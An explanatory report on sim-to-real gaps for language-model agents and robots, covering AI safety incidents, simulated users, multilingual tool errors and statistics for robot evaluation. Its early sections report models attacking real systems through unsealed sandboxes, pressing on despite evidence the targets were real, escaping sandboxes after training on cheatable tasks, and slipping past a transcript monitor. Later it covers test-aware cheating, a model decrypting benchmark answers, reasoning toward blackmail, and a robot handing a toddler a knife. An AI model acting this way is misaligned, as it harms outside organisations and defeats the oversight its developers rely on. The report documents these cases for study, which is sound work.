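OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. It is moving high-risk code into stronger sandboxes with two independent layers of network control. It also requires automatic monitoring of its most capable models' written reasoning whenever they use tools in training or evaluation. After a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. At the average pace of the Hugging Face attack, agents would take about 150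 actions in that time. OpenAI is working towards automatic shutdown for serious cases.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. The estimate is plausible, but the company improved the monitor after studying the incident, and an alert would have helped only if staff had responded differently than the on-call staff did on 27 June.

### Open connections in Anthropic's evaluations

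OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models did not have to break out of the test environments, because a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside partner that built them had left the internet connection open. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access.

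| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took passwords and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Continued the attack |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, then entered a security company's infrastructure | Concluded that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into a company's application | Eventually stopped |

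Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, so a tester who watched a few hundred runs would probably have seen nothing wrong. The first of the three incidents happened in April, but Anthropic did not find any of them until late July. The two organisations it had reached by then had not noticed the intrusions.

In a later assessment, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, from January 2026, that its first review had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. This search found all four incidents again and no others as serious.

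Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. The later assessment found that the models tended to interpret evidence in whatever way let them continue, and would risk real harm to complete an exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Developers therefore cannot rely on an agent to recognize an open sandbox and stop.

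In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models were willing to do so about 30 per cent of the time, which is still far too often when a sandbox might fail to contain them.

Monitoring can also fail when the records are intact. One of Anthropic's new monitors, which reads transcripts after a run, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it classified the environment as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. The company's live monitors, which block suspicious actions before they happen, caught the behaviour reliably in tests.

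Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the changes that followed. The company paused external hacking evaluations of unreleased models and, for several weeks, the riskier reinforcement learning environments. It has since added live monitors to both, and it had to adapt the training version so that the model would not learn to evade it. Anthropic also asked its partners to check before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed and to confirm that each exercise has a solution. It asked them to phrase limits as instructions, such as telling the model not to use the internet, because a claim that there is no internet may be false.

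During a month-long freeze on changes in the spring, Anthropic had already flagged more than 10 per cent of its training environments for problems such as broken tasks and opportunities to cheat. To measure the effect of such faults, researchers trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulated tests, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked outside systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models went as far. Another language model simulated all the tools in these tests, so the rates of such behaviour may differ on real systems. But the comparison provides stronger evidence than OpenAI's records do that flawed training tasks can produce an agent that attacks its own sandbox, so containment also depends on sound tests and solvable tasks.

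### The European Commission's response

The European Union's AI Act requires AI developers to reduce the risks of their models, and the Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. In October, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises press reports, says that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient.

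*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is now preparing formal investigations. The investigations could open in December or slip to January, and a company that broke the rules could be fined up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The Commission has said only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

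It is unclear whether the Act applies, because it exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute this reading. The main model in the Hugging Face breach was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, which seems to make the exemption more likely to apply. But GPT-5.6 Sol was also involved, and OpenAI sells a version of that model. A broad reading of the exemption could mean the Act does little to regulate internal tests, in which developers run their least understood models with the fewest safeguards.

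## Simulated tools, users and tests for language-model agents

A sealed sandbox cuts an agent off from real booking systems and real customers, so developers have to supply imitations of them. An agent that learns from imitations can do well in training and worse at work, just as a robot can. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* proposes treating this as the same problem and sorting its causes the way roboticists do, into observations, actions, the environment's responses and rewards. Here is an example of each for an agent that handles an airline's bookings:

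| Part | In training | At work | Possible mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | Customers write clear English | Customers misspell words or write in Hindi | The agent searches for the wrong city |
| Actions | One tool cancels bookings | Two tools have the same name, and one has no proper description | The agent goes by the name and picks the wrong tool |
| Responses | Every tool replies at once and in full | A booking goes through, but the confirmation times out | The agent tries again and books twice |
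| Rewards | Only a correct booking counts | Every search costs money while the customer waits | The agent runs 40 searches where three would do |

The paper is a research agenda and contains no new experiments. Most of its remedies, such as domain randomisation, come from robotics. They include a version of grounded action transformation that would turn clean simulated replies into realistic ones. The paper also proposes rewarding the agent for recovering after a tool fails.

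### Instructions in other languages

The paper's main evidence is a set of error rates that Zheng Luo and others measured in 2026. They gave models the same tasks in several languages and counted incorrect tool calls, in per cent:

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5 | 28.5 | 25.5 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 5.5 | 46.5 | 36.0 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.0 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 18.0 |
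| Llama 3.1-70B | 14.0 | 47.5 | 37.5 | 31.0 |
| Granite 4.0-H-Small | 4.0 | 40.5 | 24.5 | 19.0 |

The models often understood the request and chose the right tool, but copied a value from the customer's message without translating it. For example, if someone asks in Chinese for a flight to Beijing, the agent may enter 北京 in a system that recognises only "Beijing". All five models made fewer errors in Igbo than in Chinese, even though far less text exists in Igbo, so poor understanding of the language can't be the whole explanation. This may be because Igbo uses the Latin alphabet, so many copied names are the same as in English.

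The agent has to work out which language each tool needs. A message to a French colleague should stay in French, while an airport name may have to be in English, so a rule to translate every value into English would not solve the problem. *When the API Speaks the Wrong Language* (2026) studies the same kind of mistake, but its consistency measure requires values in the user's own language.

Newer models also do worse outside English. In *OmnilingualGAIA2*, Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues (2026) translated tasks on a simulated phone, with apps such as email and a calendar, into ten languages. They tested seven agents and counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7 per cent in English to an average of 73.6 in the other languages, and GPT-5.4 fell from 68.4 to 58.5. A smaller Qwen model had the largest drop, 18.4 points. When a task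 counted only if all three attempts succeeded, the gap for Opus widened to 17.5 points, so it was much less reliable outside English even on tasks it could solve at least once.

Part of this gap came from the test. One task asked about calendar events with certain titles, but the Spanish, Chinese and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and Opus failed all three attempts in each of those languages. Caciolai and colleagues attribute about 55 per cent of Opus's gap to genuine mistakes by the model, 35 per cent to faulty translation and 10 per cent to a checking program that rejected good answers. The extra failures mostly involved the wrong number of actions or a poor final message, rather than wrong numbers or categories. Larger models did not close the gap. Across four sizes of an older Qwen family, it was 8.1 points for the smallest model and 12.7 for the largest, because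 English scores rose faster than scores in the other languages.

*BabelArena* (Kuang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models in 23 languages. Success was 5.7 to 9.5 points lower in languages with little training text, such as Lao and Tamil, than in languages with a lot. Only 3 to 5 per cent of the failures examined were explicitly about language. But BabelArena and OmnilingualGAIA2 both translated the data behind the tools as well, so the records for a Chinese request were usually in Chinese. Neither result therefore shows whether the newest models still enter Chinese values into systems that accept only English.

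### Simulated users

An agent that serves customers or patients also needs users to talk to during training. Developers usually have a second language model play the customer and give it a written goal, such as returning a pair of shoes. A program then checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, compared simulated customers with real people. They recruited 451 people to play customers in 165 airline and shop tasks from the τ-bench benchmark, with three people on each task. They then ran the same agent on the same tasks with 31 language models playing the customers. The agent succeeded 63.6 per cent of the time with people. It succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8 per cent with the most favourable ones.

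The simulated customers made the agent's work easier. They gave their order numbers and other details up front, and they rarely got angry. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49 per cent of its messages were polite, compared with 15 per cent of people's messages, and 1 per cent were short, compared with 29 per cent of people's. An agent that trains with such customers gets little practice at asking for a missing order number or calming someone down.

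Better simulators are hard to build. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write instructions meant to make one simulator act more like a person. Some features improved, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale where 100 means a perfect match with people. Another approach is to train a model on real conversations to play the user. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, reports that assistants score substantially lower with such simulators, revealing weaknesses that don't show up with cooperative ones. But lower scores don't prove that a simulator is realistic. In the τ-bench comparison, agents also did worse with four specialised simulators than with people, apparently because those simulators were bad at following their instructions; one sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent.

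Simulated users can also make an agent look worse than it is. For *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 of the shop tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, and recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. On the hardest tasks, the agent had failed every time with a simulated user but succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time with Americans. On tasks where it had succeeded 60 per cent of the time in simulation, it succeeded only 39.0 per cent of the time. Chance may explain part of this pattern, because the researchers sorted the tasks by just five simulated runs each. An agent with a true success rate of 20 per cent on a task has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row, and the task would then seem easier with people.

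Simulated users also predicted the agent's results much less accurately for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4 per cent of the time with the former and 50.6 per cent with the latter. Among people over 55, the figures were 33.4 and 52.1 per cent. A company that tested only with simulated users could therefore miss that its agent served some customers badly. Results also depended on which model simulated the customer. Replacing one Claude model with a newer one raised the same agent's score from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent.

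Simulation may work better for programming. *SWE-Together* (2026) showed four people pairs of coding sessions and asked which session in each pair had a real user. They picked the simulated one 46 per cent of the time, which is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. This is good evidence that the simulated programmers sound real, but it does not show that an agent would succeed equally often with real and simulated programmers.

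### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a cleaning robot's policy, a language model learns from text that describes AI tests, and it can often detect when it is in one. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It creates a gap between simulation and the real world even if every simulated tool and customer is accurate, because the model may behave differently in a test than in real use.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) examined whether the internal activity of six models differs between test prompts and ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, a simple classifier that read this activity could identify the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The activity therefore contains information about whether a prompt is a test, but the result does not show that the models act on that information.

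*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses the system card, or safety report, for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity during automated tests of its behaviour. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, the readings linked the model's belief that it was being tested to a concrete choice it made. The figure was 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. As cheema points out, the report gives little or no indication of whether the belief made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers cannot tell how far to trust the other results.

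In an independent experiment, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) gave models a task with a tempting way to cheat, then added one line to the instructions stating that the environment was part of a benchmark. Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2, cheated in 34 per cent of attempts without the line and 7 per cent with it. Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, from 57 to 53 per cent. The comparison covers a single environment, and peralice calls the work tentative.

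Suppose those rates held more widely and the model recognised 80 per cent of tests. Testers would measure a cheating rate of about 12 per cent (0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 34), while the rate in real use would be 34 per cent.

Other evidence points to a smaller effect. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and others, who found that reasoning models behave much the same when they state that they are being tested. The Fable 5.1 result fits that finding, so a strong effect may be new. It may also not appear in the model's written reasoning. In its report on Mythos 5, Anthropic noted that the model did not always state its awareness.

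A model may also behave worse when it recognises a test. Gravity7's essay *The Evaluative Other* describes work at Google DeepMind in which Gemini took more unethical actions when it treated an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking game. In one case it reasoned that the puzzle's solution was blackmail. Such a test would overstate the danger the model poses, unless the model also mistook a real situation for a game, as Mythos 5 did when it attacked real systems.

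A model's awareness that it is being tested can also distort measurements of its ability. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports cases in which the model recognised a web-research benchmark and decrypted the answers instead of finding them by research.

These problems make recent safety improvements hard to interpret. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time without the usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That could reflect better training, but the test resembles a widely reported incident, so a model might recognise it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability and should be considered alongside the findings on evaluation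 awareness. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute both found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5, but they disagree on whether training or awareness of the test was responsible.

The obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic. Anthropic called for this in 2025, after Claude Sonnet 4.5 told testers that it thought they were testing it. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, could not rule out that this awareness had lowered the model's deception rates. Measured awareness has risen since then, which suggests that models are getting better at recognising tests at least as fast as developers are making them realistic. But Anthropic has changed how it measures awareness, so an exact comparison with 2025 is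 impossible.

Researchers can also try to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. In a 2025 experiment that *A Calibrated Instrument* describes, Hua and others trained a model to behave differently during tests, then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This worked on a model with a known, planted habit, and it requires access to the model's internals, which outside testers often lack. An easier method is the paired comparison used in the Fable experiment, in which testers run the same task with and without a sign that it is a test and report the difference beside the main score. A small difference makes the score more trustworthy, although the model may still recognize the version without the sign as a test.

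### Why mathematics and programming advanced first

In *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) argues that sim-to-real gaps explain why AI has advanced so unevenly. He starts with robotics, where walking is easy to simulate but using a hammer is not.

Lee counts board games, programming and mathematics among the easy areas for training in simulation. A Go program can practise against itself because the simulated game is the real game. A programming language has exact rules, so code that runs in training also runs in real use. In mathematics, the proof-checking language Lean lets a computer verify each proof. Models can therefore practise very quickly in these areas, and what they learn carries over to real tasks.

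Most office work involves other people and the wider world, which Lee considers almost impossible to simulate. A sales agent would need practice with customers who hesitate, mislead or change their minds. Without a good simulator, companies must pay people to produce training examples or deploy an agent before it works well and let it improve. Both are slower and more expensive than simulation. Lee therefore does not expect the massive disruption of other professions that many people predict for 2027 or 2028.

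The results on simulated customers support this argument, since even a customer returning a pair of shoes is hard to imitate. But they also suggest that judging the agent's work is part of the difficulty. The airline and shop databases in τ-bench are simple programs, yet people often disagreed with the benchmark's checker. They rated 70.6 per cent of the conversations it marked as failures as successful, and 33 per cent of those it marked as successes as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is fully reliable, because the benchmark has known faults and a customer cannot see whether the agent really changed the database. Lean does not have this problem when it checks a proof, but a lawyer's agent could have perfect copies of every legal database and still lack a trustworthy score for its advice.

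Lee's forecast fails if general skills carry over from tasks that are easy to simulate to those that are not. An agent that could learn a new job from a few dozen real conversations would not need a million simulated ones, so the slowness of real practice would matter much less. There is some evidence of progress toward such agents. In OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI in unfamiliar environments, described a step change in how efficiently the model learns them. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the models designed three working electronic devices from scratch and made substantial progress on robotics tests.

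These achievements go well beyond mathematics and code, and they weaken any claim that models improve only at what they have practised in an exact simulator. However, it takes longer to check whether an agent has negotiated or taught well than whether a circuit works, so the results are stronger evidence that AI can learn a wider range of work than that it will soon learn work with people. A better test of Lee's argument would be whether a model with little practice in a profession quickly reaches an expert's standard with real clients.

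### Learning from real users

Agents can learn from the people they serve instead of simulated users, but progress is slow. Suppose an airline's agent succeeds in 64 per cent of conversations, and an update raises that to 66 per cent. The airline would need roughly 9,000 conversations with each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement with an ordinary statistical test. To detect the same change for a group that makes up 5 per cent of its customers, it would need about 180,000 conversations with each version. If the airline looked only at the average, it could adopt an update that helps most customers but makes the agent worse for that group.

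Exploration can also harm real customers. An agent that loses a booking in simulation harms no one, but the same mistake could make a real passenger miss a funeral. Customers' reactions are also an imperfect reward, as OpenAI found when an update that used thumbs-up ratings made GPT-4o sycophantic. An agent that confidently promises a refund may get a high rating at the end of the conversation, even if the money never arrives. Companies could reduce this problem by scoring the conversation only once they know whether the refund was paid, but that would make learning even slower.

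Zhou and colleagues recommend combining evidence from simulated users and real people. Researchers can use simulated users to compare many agents, then have people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking holds. Researchers should also test a simulator on different human conversations from those they used to improve it. Training could combine simulated and real users too. An airline could let its agent practise with simulated customers first, then learn from real conversations how to ask clearer questions, while an employee still approves every cancellation and refund.

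## How well results in simulation predict results in the world

A hospital choosing a policy for its cleaning robot might use a simulator to support any of these claims:

- Policy A is better than policy B.
- Policy A cleans 90 per cent of rooms.
- Policy A injures someone on fewer than one run in 1,000.

Comparing two policies requires less accuracy from a simulator than predicting their scores or the injuries they will cause. If the simulated floor has too much grip and this raises every policy's score by 20 points, policy A still beats policy B, but a predicted score of 90 per cent for either one would be wrong. A simulator can also get the average score right and still leave out a glass door that causes injuries, because an event that happens once in 1,000 runs barely affects the average.

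Comparing two policies in the real world usually takes fewer runs than estimating a success rate, which takes fewer than showing that a serious failure is rare. Suppose a hospital is testing two cleaning policies, and A cleans 90 per cent of rooms while B cleans 60 per cent. About 32 runs of each give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with an ordinary statistical test. Estimating A's rate to within 5 points takes about 140 runs. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that injuries are rarer than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 runs without an injury. Comparing nearly equal policies can take even more. Distinguishing 90 per cent from 89 would take nearly 15,000 runs of each, though the hospital would lose little by choosing the wrong one.

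### Comparing the same policies in both settings

Researchers check a simulator by running the same policies in simulation and in reality. Here are invented results for two simulators, as percentages of rooms cleaned:

| Policy | Real ward | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 90 | 60 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 70 |
| C | 50 | 70 | 50 |
| D | 40 | 60 | 40 |

Simulator X is right about every comparison and wrong about every rate. Simulator Y has the right average but picks the wrong winner.

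The usual measure of agreement is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the simulated and real scores lie exactly on a rising straight line. It is 1 for X and 0.8 for Y. The Spearman correlation does the same calculation on the policies' ranks. As *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) points out, Spearman ignores how much worse a wrongly ranked policy really is. Many robotics papers therefore add the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

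$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{j}\, |R_i - R_j|$$

Here n is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The maximum covers only the policies j that the simulator ranks in the wrong order relative to i, and it is zero if there are none. Simulator X has an MMRV of 0. Simulator Y swaps A and B, whose real success rates are 10 points apart, so its MMRV is (10 + 10 + 0 + 0)/4, or 5 points.

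None of these measures shows that X scores every policy 20 points too high. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests surgical-robot policies in a generated video world, also reports the mean bias error, which is the sim-to-real gap (the simulated rate minus the real one) averaged over the tested policies. It is 20 points for X and 0 for Y.

### Tests in generated video worlds

In a video world, a model trained on recordings generates what the robot's cameras would see after each movement, so nobody has to program the physics. Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed robot in a video world in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025). They used five tasks, with 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and checked the predictions in more than 1,600 real trials. The video world ranked the policies accurately,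 but its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones.

The researchers then edited the scenes to add coloured cloths, soft toys or unfamiliar objects, and built matching scenes in the laboratory. For their best policy, the video world correctly predicted that unfamiliar objects would lower the success rate most and soft toys least, but it still underestimated the success rates.

The researchers also used the video world to look for dangerous behaviour. The robot touched a person's hand when told to grab a red block quickly, and it closed a laptop with scissors lying inside when told to close it. Both failures happened again in the real world with props. Reproducing a simulated failure in the real world is strong evidence that the policy can fail that way, but finding no failures in simulation is much weaker evidence of safety, particularly here, because each episode lasted eight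 seconds and objects sometimes appeared from nowhere in the generated video.

Other studies report similar agreement:

- *RoboWorld* (2026) compared eight policies with a leaderboard of real-robot results and found a Pearson correlation of 0.989. Agreement improved with the number of trials.
- *WorldComposer* (2026), which builds simulated variations of real scenes, found a correlation of 0.91 for four types of policy on three tasks.
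- *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) used four tasks, with 20 starting positions for each, and found strong correlations. Its simulated scores were slightly too high.
- *RobotArena ∞* (2025) checked three policies on one task, putting a carrot on a plate. Two succeeded in both settings and the third failed in both.

These results are good evidence that simulators can separate strong policies from weak ones, but not that they can predict success rates accurately. One video world model underestimated success rates and another overestimated them, so a team with a new simulator would not know which way to correct its estimates.

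### What a high correlation leaves open

A high correlation between simulated and real scores does not guarantee a good choice of policy. Suppose policy A cleans 90 per cent of corridors and 30 per cent of kitchens, while policy B cleans 80 per cent and 40 per cent. A simulator that gives both policies 85 on corridors and 35 on kitchens provides no basis for choosing between them. Its scores still have a correlation of 0.98 with the four real ones, because they reflect how much harder kitchens are than corridors. Researchers often combine tasks in a single correlation like this. *H2RBench* (2026), for example, calculates correlations over 16 pairs of method and task, although it also reports the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV).

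*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) calculates the most success a team could lose by trusting a simulator, given only the correlation between its results and real-world results. If a team picks a policy separately for each task from 15 or more candidates, a correlation of 0.9 does not limit the possible loss. Of 51 correlations in 11 robotics papers, none guaranteed a choice within five points of the best. The highest, 0.995, still allowed a loss of 14.4 points.

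The MMRV gives a better guarantee for choices within a task. With five policies and no ties for first place, an MMRV of 2 points or less means the average loss is at most 5 points. But the MMRV compares policies only within tasks, so it may not show which one is best overall. A team using a video world called WorldGym to choose a single policy for every task could have lost 52 points even with a perfect MMRV. Viola therefore recommends publishing the full tables of real and simulated scores.

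Choosing policies by their simulated results usually loses far less than the worst case. Choosing with WorldGym lost an average of 1.2 points per task, and WorldGym also correctly identified the best single policy. But choosing with one version of SIMPLER, a widely used simulator, lost 19.7 points per task, about twice as much as using the best single policy for every task.

The real scores are uncertain too. AutoEval, a system that scores robot trials automatically, chose the best policy on every task in its published results. But each policy had only 50 trials per task, so those results guarantee only that the chosen policy is within 30 points of the best. Guaranteeing a choice within five points would take about 1,000 trials of each policy on each task. Simulators are still useful for shortlisting policies for real tests. If the published rates were exact, shortlisting would have cut the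 number of real trials by between 21 and 100 per cent in seven of the eight robot comparisons Viola examined.

### A cheap test bed for connected devices

Few groups can afford hundreds of real trials on robots. In July 2026, Zhou and colleagues presented a video-game set-up meant to make such measurements affordable for research on connected devices, such as the sensors and switches in a smart building. Its parts cost less than $400, not including the two computers it needs. A bad policy loses a game of Breakout, so testing it does not risk starting a fire.

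The platform separates two causes of the gap, camera input and real-time control. In an intermediate version, the learner watches the screen through a camera, but the game pauses until it chooses an action. A policy trained this way reached about 0.65 of average human performance. In the full version, where the game keeps running and every key press lasts 116 milliseconds, the figure was 0.49, so real-time control seems to make the task harder even after the learner has adapted to the camera. Each figure comes from a single trained policy, so luck in training may account for some of the difference.

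More simulated trials cannot make up for an inaccurate simulator. The policy trained in simulation had a simulated score of 11.6, based on 100 games, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 11.3 to 12.0. Its score on the real set-up was only 0.02. Running a million simulated games would have narrowed the interval around 11.6, but the estimate would have been just as far from the real score.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gap between simulated and real performance for only one simulation-trained policy, so they could not test whether policies that do better in simulation also do better in the real world. Other groups could test this by running a dozen policies on the same equipment.

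### How little a few clean trials prove

Real trials have the opposite problem, because they take place in the right world but there are usually too few of them. If a policy fails on a fraction p of runs, the chance of n runs in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with a clean record at 95 per cent confidence is the one that makes this chance 5 per cent:

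$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

| Runs, all without failure | Highest compatible failure rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the robot's future work. For example, ten runs down the same dry corridor provide almost no evidence about how the robot will perform in a wet one.

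A simulator can supply the missing runs only if it predicts failures correctly, and its overall accuracy doesn't show whether it does. Viola cites John Finley's 1884 tornado forecasts, which were 96.6 per cent correct. Forecasting "no tornado" every time would have been 98.2 per cent correct. Similarly, if a robot injures someone once in 1,000 runs, a simulator that never predicts an injury is right 99.9 per cent of the time. To test whether a simulator can predict injuries, engineers would need to compare its predictions with real injuries, and 3,000 real runs would produce about three.

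Shared testing could help with more common failures. *Real robot evaluations need open failure logs* (O'Shei, 2026) describes RoboColosseum, a project with Hugging Face. The plan is to run 10,000 hours of tests on more than 100 physical robots and publish every run, including the failures. At five minutes per run, that would be 120,000 runs, or 1,200 for each of 100 policies. If a policy never failed in its 1,200 runs, we could estimate that its failure rate was below about 0.25 per cent.

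### Two humanoid robots in November 2026

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested general-purpose language models on a simulated Unitree G1. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice episodes and kept only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 episodes, ahead of Claude Fable 5.2, which succeeded in 43.

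This shows that a model not built specially for robots can learn to operate a simulated humanoid from very little practice. But Astra's ability was uneven, and 30 of its 61 successes came from the three tasks it completed on every attempt: playing a toy piano, using an abacus and fitting parts on a conveyor. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. Each model had only ten scored attempts at each task, so a model that failed every time could still have a true success rate of up to 26 per cent.

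The result does not show how often Astra would succeed with a real G1. The company's earlier test with physical robots used arms instead of a humanoid, so the simulated score of 61 can't be checked against it. Dishes and laundry also depend on contact and soft materials, which simulators model poorly.

The other result comes from working production lines. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a new Google DeepMind model for controlling robots. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid used the model at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The robot moved metal brackets from bulk bins into containers in the order the line needed, with a reported success rate of 96 per cent. A second model kept track of the overall job.

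The robot handled parts in a real factory, which is better evidence of practical use than any simulated score. But the companies did not disclose the number of trials, how long each took or the pace of the line. If the 96 per cent success rate comes from 24 successes in 25 trials, the true rate could be from about 80 to 99.9 per cent. If it comes from 960 in 1,000, the range is about 95 to 97 per cent. Even a true rate of exactly 96 per cent would mean 40 failures in every 1,000 attempts. The figure also does not separate minor failures, such as dropping a bracket, from dangerous ones, such as hitting a worker.

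The figure also covers only one job. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives success rates for other tasks, including 93 per cent for closing a toolbox, 75 for taking down a hanging cup and 52 for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. In 宋 (2026), *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, says that performance fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real line, after a few weeks of further training. That is encouraging, but nobody can calculate the gap without scores from before and after the move.

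One robot had extra training for a single job, while the other was tested on ten jobs after brief practice, so the figures of 96 and 61 do not establish that Google DeepMind's model is better.

*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday scenarios. The models were nearly always safe when they only had to describe what they would do. But when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so the results don't measure how often robots would cause harm in the real world, and a language model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Still, the written test failed to predict behaviour even in a simulator, so it is a poor basis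 for trusting a real robot.

### Doyle's catch and the school buses

David Alderson and the control engineer John C. Doyle wrote in 2010 that modern simulation and rapid prototyping let engineers demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. The real world is much less tidy, and making a system robust enough for it can take far more work than the demonstration did. The safety researcher David Woods later called this problem Doyle's catch.

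Waymo tests the software for its driverless taxis in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads, and by July 2025 the taxis had driven more than 100 million miles with nobody at the wheel. That September, one of them drove around a stopped school bus in Atlanta while children were getting off, even though the bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out.

The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation in October. It thought similar incidents had probably happened before, because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, soon reported 19 cases since the start of the school year. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles. The recall consisted of a software update, which Waymo said it had installed across the fleet by 17 November, but the district reported further cases after that date. In January 2026,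 the National Transportation Safety Board also opened an investigation.

Waymo said that nobody had been hurt, so a safety record based only on injuries would not have shown the problem. The district's count also doesn't include how many stopped buses the cars met, and without that number nobody can calculate a failure rate or tell how much the update improved it.

Waymo researchers have published driving policies that combine imitation of recorded driving with reinforcement learning in simulation. The company has not published the full training method for the recalled software, so the fault cannot be blamed on reinforcement learning or on an inaccurate simulator. The case is evidence that a good average over a hundred million miles does not rule out a dangerous fault in one uncommon situation.

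### Releasing a policy in stages

Since no test before release covers everything, engineers can limit how many people a new policy could harm while they collect evidence. In a staged release, the policy starts where mistakes do little damage and moves on only after meeting criteria that its developers fixed in advance. A hospital might use a plan like this for its cleaning robot:

| Stage | Move on after | Failure rate ruled out | Turn back if |
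|---|---|---|---|
| Empty ward, with dummies as patients | 300 runs without a hard collision | Above 1% | The robot hits a dummy hard |
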